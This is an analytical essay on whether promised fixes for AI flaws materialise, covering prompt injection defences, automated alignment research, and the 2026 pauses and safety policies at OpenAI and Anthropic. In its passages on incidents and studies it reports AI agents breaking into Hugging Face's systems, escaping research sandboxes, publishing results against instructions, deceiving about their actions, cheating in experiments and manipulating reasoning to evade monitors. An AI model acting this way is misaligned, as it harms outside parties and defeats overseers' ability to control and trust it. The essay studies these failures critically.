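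| Prompt injection, repaired inside the model | Near-zero success for most attacks | Over 90% success against most defences, October 2025 | No | Only against known attacks | No |

The flaws that meet all the rules are the ones that later work has largely fixed. Errors in long answers are partly fixed, because web search provides the right source but the model may still misreport it. For altered images and prompt injection, the rule about clear success is the hardest to meet, because a defence can pass every existing test and fail the next week, when someone invents a new attack.

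Limiting what an agent can do works much better than trying to repair the model. An agent that can't send email won't send one, however cleverly an attacker phrases the request, and anyone can verify this. Security engineers have used such limits for decades. These limits reduce what an attacker can achieve by misleading the model, but they don't make the model harder to mislead.

Whether a fix passes the rules also depends on how we describe the problem. Microsoft's repair passes if the problem is that a program misjudges some people's faces. If the problem is whether police should use face recognition at all, a more accurate program doesn't solve it and could make it worse. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz suggest using the rules to screen technologies as one step in a wider decision, which seems about right.

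### Does lack of skill explain the pattern?

Most of this record fits the proposal that flaws caused by a lack of skill shrink, while those sustained by adversaries or poor measurement persist. SQL injection is an exception. Its attackers were as inventive as those who attack language models, but programmers defeated them by separating commands from data, which works even against inputs nobody has anticipated. An adversary therefore makes a flaw persist mainly when engineers have no such barrier and must respond to attacks one kind at a time.

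False statements also complicate the proposal, because developers already had the skill to fix part of the problem. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 answered nearly every question whether or not it knew the answer, and within six months another company's model was declining more than a third of them. Developers could make that change once they valued it, which suggests that poor measurement is sometimes a choice. Audits of face analysis support this, since the companies whose errors the auditors had published improved, while Amazon's program still had a high error rate.

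It is also easy to reason backwards, calling every repaired flaw a lack of skill and every persistent one something deeper. Six flaws are too few to prove a pattern, and someone else might have chosen six others. A fairer test is to classify flaws now and check the results later. If the pattern is real, models should keep making fewer errors on questions with known answers, unsupported claims in long answers should fall more slowly, and defences that rely only on training a model to resist prompt injection should keep failing against new attacks. If a defence that relied only on such training survived two years of determined, well-funded attacks, that would be strong evidence against the pattern.

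## Can AI be relied on to produce the fixes?

OpenAI already uses an AI system to find prompt injections before criminals do. AI companies hope to extend this to safety research in general, so that more capable AI will find fixes that people can't. Older industries, such as aircraft manufacturing, did not expect their products to fix their own flaws.

The companies most want AI's help with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, even when nobody is checking. Neither the fix nor the AI helper that is supposed to find it exists yet. An ordinary promised fix has to meet four conditions. Here, someone also has to build the helper, and people have to be able to tell whether its answers are right. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all six is about 26%, compared with 41% for four. But a good helper should raise the chance that anyone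 finds a fix at all, which matters most where human researchers are stuck.

### From Superalignment to an automated researcher

In July 2023, a month after Altman answered Bagler, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) admitted that the company had no way to control an AI much smarter than people. Developers train models partly by having people judge their answers, and people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. OpenAI therefore planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on a vast amount of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step.

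Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside a model. They also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests would catch them. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Their definition of success was stricter than Suleyman's for hallucinations, because it required them to convince other researchers that they had solved the problem.

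The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One said OpenAI had never explained how to count the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. The six were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

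Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk as the company grew, because the 20% referred only to what OpenAI had in July 2023. If the total had then grown fivefold, the same amount would have been 4% of it. Anyone judging such a promise should therefore ask what resources the developer is devoting to the fix, as well as when it expects to finish.

OpenAI kept the idea after it closed the Superalignment team. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says that such a system could also work on safety and alignment. The Superalignment team had hoped to solve the alignment problem by July 2027, eight months before OpenAI's target date for the automated researcher.

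OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. It also warns against assuming that safety research will keep pace. Of the tasks its agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still needed at least one human intervention.

### What automated researchers can do so far

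The most encouraging evidence comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten flaws in small language models, including deception, hallucination, jailbreaks, prompt injection and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

Five agents worked in parallel on each flaw for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, got a score and tried again. Chen and colleagues did not let the agents see the test questions or train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

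For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the training had closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

If a model resisted 60% of jailbreaks before training and 80% afterwards, it closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each flaw and combined the scores using a geometric mean. If a method brought no improvement on just one benchmark, it scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on a single test. They also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

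The best methods reduced all ten flaws, and the models improved on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held in simulated conversations of up to five turns and in models up to 4.7 times as large. But in one set of runs on sycophancy, the full system reduced the flaw without removing it, closing less than 30% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the flaws and had up to eight hours for each method. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

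Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the agents could test and revise their ideas and the human researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. For three of the seven flaws, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, which suggests it is hard to get a method right without trying it. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose the tests, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine them. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150 an hour.

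The prompt injection result calls for particular caution because earlier defences did well on fixed tests and then failed against attackers who adapted to them. Chen and colleagues used mostly fixed tests and short simulated conversations, so their agents may have found defences with the same weakness.

A second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a different kind of problem and got much worse results. It gave agents the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could search the web without finding the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike the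 data it was trained on. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model and further credit for experiments.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions graded the papers as conference reviewers would. On a scale of 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

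The agents began with ideas similar to those the original researchers had tried first, but dropped them after small, weak tests. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made much the same mistakes in a repeat of one project, although it spent the whole budget in about two days.

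Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they already had answers of their own. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models may do better. But the agents exceeded expectations in engineering. Before the results were in, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

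Together, the studies suggest that AI agents are good at improving a score that people have already defined, but much worse at deciding which experiment would answer a question. The record of past fixes shows the same divide, with later work mostly repairing the flaws that had a clear test of success. If this pattern holds, AI will mainly speed up repairs that were likely to come anyway and help less with flaws that have resisted repair for years.

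### Does the helper have to be trustworthy first?

AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, summarises the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher and "then using it to solve the rest of the problem". Critics object that making an AI trustworthy is the problem the plan is supposed to solve. If we can't tell whether a capable AI is aligned, we can't safely rely on its advice about alignment, because it could sabotage the research or recommend a method that protects its own goals.

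In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found this argument circular because it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI.

The plan is not circular if the first helper is weak enough for people to check by other means. People could confirm that this helper is honest and use it to test a slightly more capable one, which would then help test the next. Chen and colleagues tried such a step by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some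 alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten flaws in the study.

In the same study, Chen and colleagues had another AI system look for cheating in the records of 1,601 attempts, and it found 39 cases. In most of them, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In a few, it tried to disguise training data that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so we can't infer that the monitor would catch an agent that was.

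A long chain of helpers can also fail at any handover, so small doubts about each handover add up, although later helpers might catch some earlier mistakes. The early handovers should be the easiest to check. But one of the main ways developers look for misbehaviour is by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Pachocki says they can rely on this less and less. Kahn explains that advanced models can manipulate this reasoning, and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

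### Could people check its work?

Even an honest AI might mislead people by making mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk, setting aside the possibility of sabotage. The researchers, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, safe model reveals about a much more powerful one.

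Developers train models to produce work that people approve of. If reviewers regularly miss a certain kind of mistake, training won't remove it, so the mistakes that remain will be the ones people are worst at spotting. AI systems also make errors that no person would make, so people don't expect them. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

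The evidence from AI-written papers is also hard to combine. Suppose that ten such papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and that each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 10%. Papers written by copies of one model are especially likely to share an assumption that nobody has noticed.

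Human researchers make these kinds of mistakes too, and science usually corrects them eventually. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues reply that developers may not get the same chance with alignment, because they might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

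They discuss two possible remedies. Developers could train the helper on similar tasks that people can judge, and hope that its skill carries over to the harder ones. But checking whether it does requires someone who can judge the harder tasks. Or developers could break a difficult judgement into parts that people can check, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. Some of those parts would still be hard to judge, and existing methods don't properly handle pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumption. Researchers are working on both remedies, so the plan to use AI to find the fixes also depends on promised fixes.

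The best reason for optimism is that checking a result is often easier than discovering it. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted either paper and found many of the faults that the human experts found. But both papers were poor, so we don't know whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

How far to trust an AI-made fix therefore depends on what the AI has produced. If it designs an ingredient checker for the hospital kitchen, the staff can test the checker on a thousand recipes, and it doesn't matter who or what invented it. If it writes a long report arguing that the recipe tool is now safe, the hospital has to judge the argument.

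### Does the hazard arrive faster too?

An AI that can do alignment research can probably also help to build more powerful AI. Suppose that people working alone would need three years to find a fix and five years to build the dangerous system it is for, which leaves a margin of two years. If automation makes both kinds of work four times as fast, the fix takes nine months and the system takes 15, so the margin shrinks to six months. If automation only doubles the pace of safety research, the fix takes 18 months and arrives three months after the system. (These numbers are invented.)

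Chen and colleagues expect AI agents to help safety research less than capabilities research, which usually gets quicker feedback. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. Harder flaws may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and a fix for one of those would take far longer to test.

Developers can reply that they control the balance. They could assign most of their agents to safety research, or stop training more capable models while the existing ones work on fixes. Pachocki supports something like this in the essay where he calls for defensive systems. He writes that confidence in safety has to constrain how fast companies scale up, and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. This largely answers the objection if companies follow through, but the Superalignment team's experience suggests that safety researchers may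 lose the competition for computing power.

### Is alignment nearly solved?

Some researchers now think a breakthrough by an automated researcher may be unnecessary. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he expected current methods to be enough. The following month, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so it doesn't rely on a promised fix.

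The optimists have two main reasons. The first is that language models learn a good deal about human values from the human writing they are trained on, whereas researchers once worried that an AI would have to learn those values from scratch by trial and error. The second is that progress has been fairly gradual, which was the condition for Rohin Shah's optimism. Garriga-Alonso thinks we can fail at alignment many times and still be all right, because no single new model will be so far ahead of the others that its developers get only one chance.

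Other researchers accept much of this but still think the hardest part lies ahead. Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards model by model, but he says they are working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, also expect the main difficulty to come when AI systems are smarter than the people overseeing them, though Greenblatt says methods for extending human oversight have worked better than he expected. Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but doubts companies will build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer".

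The two groups mostly agree about existing models and disagree about whether the same methods will work on much more capable ones. Good behaviour by today's models is only indirect evidence on that question. In September 2026 Pachocki, who sees OpenAI's newest models before the public does, sided with the more cautious group, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Even Dalrymple's lower figure is roughly a one in 20 chance of extinction, far above the risk of collapse that safety engineers would accept for a bridge.

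### Could a fix make things worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* that even a fix that works for a while could do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

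Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will certainly fail at some point. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. If we add safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

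It follows that we shouldn't add the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, since anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. They don't apply it to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later.

The philosophers consider three responses. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. The philosophers answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety takes great precision, while causing damage requires none. They add that if AI provides the protection, its abilities to protect and to harm will both fluctuate as they grow, and one period when it can do more harm than it can prevent could lead to disaster.

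The second response is mitigation, or limiting the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same obstacles and may also delay the failure until AI is more powerful. The third, which they call holism, is to consider the whole course of events instead of just the first failure. A holist may hope that people will learn from the failure or that AI's benefits will outweigh it. Or a holist may think disaster is coming anyway and we should prevent what harm we can before then. Cappelen and colleagues reply that people may learn too slowly, that the benefits are speculative, and that making AI look safe could attract money and bring the disaster forward.

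The first premise is open to doubt, since nobody can be certain that AI will fail, but a little doubt is not enough to defeat the argument. Suppose that without the fix a failure is certain and does 10 units of harm, and that with the fix any failure comes later and does 30 units. The fix is then worthwhile only if it has more than a two in three chance of preventing the failure altogether.

The second premise is the weakest, because it uses AI's power at the first failure to measure how bad the overall outcome will be. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case where this measure fails. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but it is plainly the right thing to do. They also concede that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, because a falling climber could grab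 one and be hurt less, even from a greater height.

They reply that the AI case is more complicated than the terrorist case, because preventing an early disaster might make later ones more likely. That may be true of some fixes, but it has to be shown for each one. Limiting the recipe tool to tested recipes, for example, prevents allergic reactions this year and doesn't make any future AI more powerful.

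The argument is stronger against a fix that lets developers build more powerful systems. An automated alignment researcher could easily be such a fix, since it can also work on capabilities. Suppose it reduces the visible faults in today's models, and its developers take this as permission to train much more capable ones. If the fix then fails on those models, it could lead to more harm than the old faults would have caused. Developers could avoid this by not training more capable models until they had tested the fix independently.

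## What have AI developers done when the fix was not ready?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had no reliable way to keep such agents within their limits. Over the following months, it paused training twice, cancelled the release of a model, and proposed that developers document the safety of their most capable models before training them further. In February, by contrast, Anthropic had withdrawn a pledge to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

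### Release in steps, or promise to stop

OpenAI's usual approach is iterative deployment, releasing a system in steps and correcting its faults as use reveals them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) defends this approach and discusses a model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI first allowed limited, monitored use inside the company, and the model misbehaved in ways that tests had missed. In one case, it was told to post some results only to an internal chat channel, but it published them on a public website.

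OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can interrupt it. OpenAI then restored limited access. Its main argument for this approach is that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

Trial and error with a small, monitored group is much safer than with the public, and OpenAI could stop whenever it chose. But by the time OpenAI withdrew the published results, people outside the company had seen them and used them in their own work. This did no harm, because the results were only a faster way to train a small language model. If OpenAI had published a confidential record instead, it could not have recalled that either.

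The evidence for restoring access was modest. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. A fix that handles known failures may still miss new ones, as most published defences against prompt injection did.

Some developers have made conditional commitments, in which they name a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, and promise not to go further with a model that has it until the safeguards are ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compares three early policies of this kind, all of which set conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs adequate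 safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

A developer can follow both policies, as OpenAI does, but they differ in the burden of proof. Under iterative deployment, use continues until someone finds a fault, whereas under a conditional commitment the developer holds the work back until someone shows that the safeguards are good enough.

### Anthropic's pledge

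In September 2023, Anthropic made the best-known commitment to stop, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outpaced the company's safety procedures. Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to work them out later, so even this pledge depended on a future solution.

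The pledge did have some effect. To meet level 3, Anthropic developed filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated that level in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) considered the cost reasonable but doubted that a company could meet the higher levels alone.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. One of Anthropic's reasons was that some of the necessary safeguards don't exist. The research organisation RAND says meeting its highest standard for protecting a model from theft is "currently not possible" and expects it to require government help, but governments had been slow to act on AI safety.

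Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

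The company kept its existing safeguards. It now also publishes safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, such as one that could double the pace of AI research, if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a delay if all its competitors can make that argument and it can't match their safeguards.

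Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on how people had understood it. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote had always allowed exceptions. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", but from the second version Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky (2026) acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the LessWrong copy thought it would be "kinda weird" if an earlier promise to delay had silently excluded cases where other developers did not delay.

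Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They think breaking a pledge to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, but they don't expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic admits that a risk is too high and explains why it is going ahead. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

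They still ended up liking the new policy more than they had at first. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred honesty to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. The old pledge had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

In one respect, the new policy is close to the permission reading of the critic's argument, because Anthropic has to explain in each report why a model's benefits justify its present risks, and a plan for better safeguards isn't such an explanation. But Anthropic can now cite its competitors' behaviour as a reason to go ahead, so it could go ahead with a model whose risks it considers high. If that reasoning plays a major part, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the report.

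### The summer pause

The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity skills under reduced safeguards. OpenAI attributed it mainly to a research model that it used only internally. AI agents can therefore put outsiders at risk well before release, and withholding a product doesn't end that risk.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how, immediately after the incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The company then checked each piece of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release.

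OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published the post, but other work continued. OpenAI ran smaller training runs and tests to see how its models behaved, and it moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. It announced no interruption to products already on sale.

OpenAI also slowed down because it had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have "Critical" cybersecurity ability, the level at which its own framework requires safeguards during development. This conditional commitment worked roughly as intended, because OpenAI kept many Astra experiments on hold until it had moved them to systems that met its new security standard.

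OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore still act for about an hour before anyone stopped it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

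OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, which would let its safeguards keep up with more capable agents. But it didn't offer this promised fix as a reason to restart before the other measures were in place.

### Eleven days in September

The new controls did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models. It said it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, in a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul*. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but that doesn't fit OpenAI's account, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarises a later OpenAI post, gives 20 September.

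During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, got out of their closed environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its ability to shut work down. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing.

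This is better evidence than a replay of old incidents, because the attackers could adapt to the defences. But the word "trivially" does not rule out harder routes, and a more capable model might find one. OpenAI also designed the repairs, ran the tests and decided that the results were good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

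Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that their trial review of some of OpenAI's safeguards earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the repairs. Their review was separate from the work OpenAI did during the September pause, so it doesn't show whether that work succeeded.

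One of the flaws that OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version at the time. People who relied on the released versions remained unprotected for months.

OpenAI's most important change was to disconnect frontier training from the live internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. In its November post, the company wrote that it relies heavily on containment because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". In other words, OpenAI based its decision on the protection it already had and did not count on future alignment research.

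OpenAI's agents in training now use a stored copy of web material instead of the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be. An open-ended restriction is safer than an undated promise of a fix, because the protection stays in place during any delay. But unless OpenAI says which safeguards it requires, outsiders will have no way to tell whether it has lifted the restriction too early.

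By November, OpenAI had also built what it calls a control room. The room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports, but someone has to notice the problem and give the order first.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

While training was on hold, OpenAI made a separate decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models whose training it had paused. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the new model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was more deceptive about which actions it had taken, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

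OpenAI withheld the model rather than release it and promise an update. It plans to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, and in one sense it was, since companies often drop products that fail their tests.

OpenAI also gave up less by waiting than it might have, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier. Its customers lost only whatever improvement the new version would have brought. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model that is less safe than the one it already sells, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a flawed model far more capable than anything on the market.

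### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposed that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

OpenAI's proposed guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave, contain it and monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposals to check training data by hand, keep records that agents can't alter, and track whether a model recognises that it is being tested. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a training run. The run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert in time. Managers'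 performance reviews would take account of the safety case and how they handled incidents.

Under OpenAI's proposal, a training run could continue only if someone had justified it given its current safeguards. A plan to make agents behave better next year would not be enough, which is very close to the critic's conclusion. The proposal also treats a training run as an activity that can harm outsiders, which is sensible after the Hugging Face incident.

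However, the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or by customers. A developer could keep selling a browser agent that is vulnerable to prompt injection without a safety case. OpenAI's November post partly addresses this by describing a review before each stage up to release.

OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments, so a document without such an argument is a record of precautions rather than a weaker safety case. If training continues based on such records while OpenAI learns to write proper safety cases, the safety case is itself a promised fix.

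OpenAI says the difficulty arises because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. That is a fair description of the problem. But an engineer who couldn't predict how a machine would behave would normally restrict it more. OpenAI's strongest step in that direction was to take training offline.

Thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but would still not make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted OpenAI to count an attempted breach as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He would also give a veto to the board and to technical staff, because the managers OpenAI lists are all at a similar level.

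Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by the blogger thezvi, wants a stricter rule. He complained that OpenAI treats training as something that must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He would allow training only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. thezvi replied that some interference could be acceptable if OpenAI could afford to pay for the damage and did pay, but not if the damage might be unlimited. Whether payment is enough may depend on what a break-in does, because a company can pay for repairs but can't make stolen data secret again.

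### Would stopping alone make things worse?

The most serious objection to all these pauses is Anthropic's argument that if a developer stopped, less careful rivals would take its place and the world would be worse off. A developer can make this argument even while admitting that its system is dangerous and that no fix is in sight.

Withdrawing a flawed model can increase harm if enough of its users move to a more harmful rival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of users move to a rival whose model does 1.5 times as much harm per user, and the rest stop using AI. The total harm from these users' AI systems is then 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times what it was. If only half of them move, it falls to 0.75 times the old level. The existence of rivals is therefore not enough to show that withdrawal would make things worse. The developer also needs evidence about where its users would go and how harmful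 the alternative is.

The argument is weaker for accidents during training. OpenAI's own test harmed Hugging Face. If OpenAI runs fewer dangerous tests, its rivals don't have to run more, so a pause removes that harm without moving it elsewhere.

The argument against pausing is stronger for long pauses. A company that stopped for two years might lose its best researchers, its influence over industry standards and the money for safety work. OpenAI's 11-day pause was too short to show whether this would happen. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

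Rivals may also respond to a pause by slowing down. In September, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had a clear lead, hold back its next top models until the end of the year unless someone caught up. Anthropic decided to delay the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. But it said the decision had nothing to do with safety incidents, so we can't treat the delay as a response to OpenAI's pause.

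Williams and Freund reply that a pause by a leading developer would be a credible sign that it took the danger seriously, and could help persuade governments and competitors to act. They add that if Anthropic thinks only collective action will work, it should push harder for regulation. They say it could also make commitments that would put it at little disadvantage in a race, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

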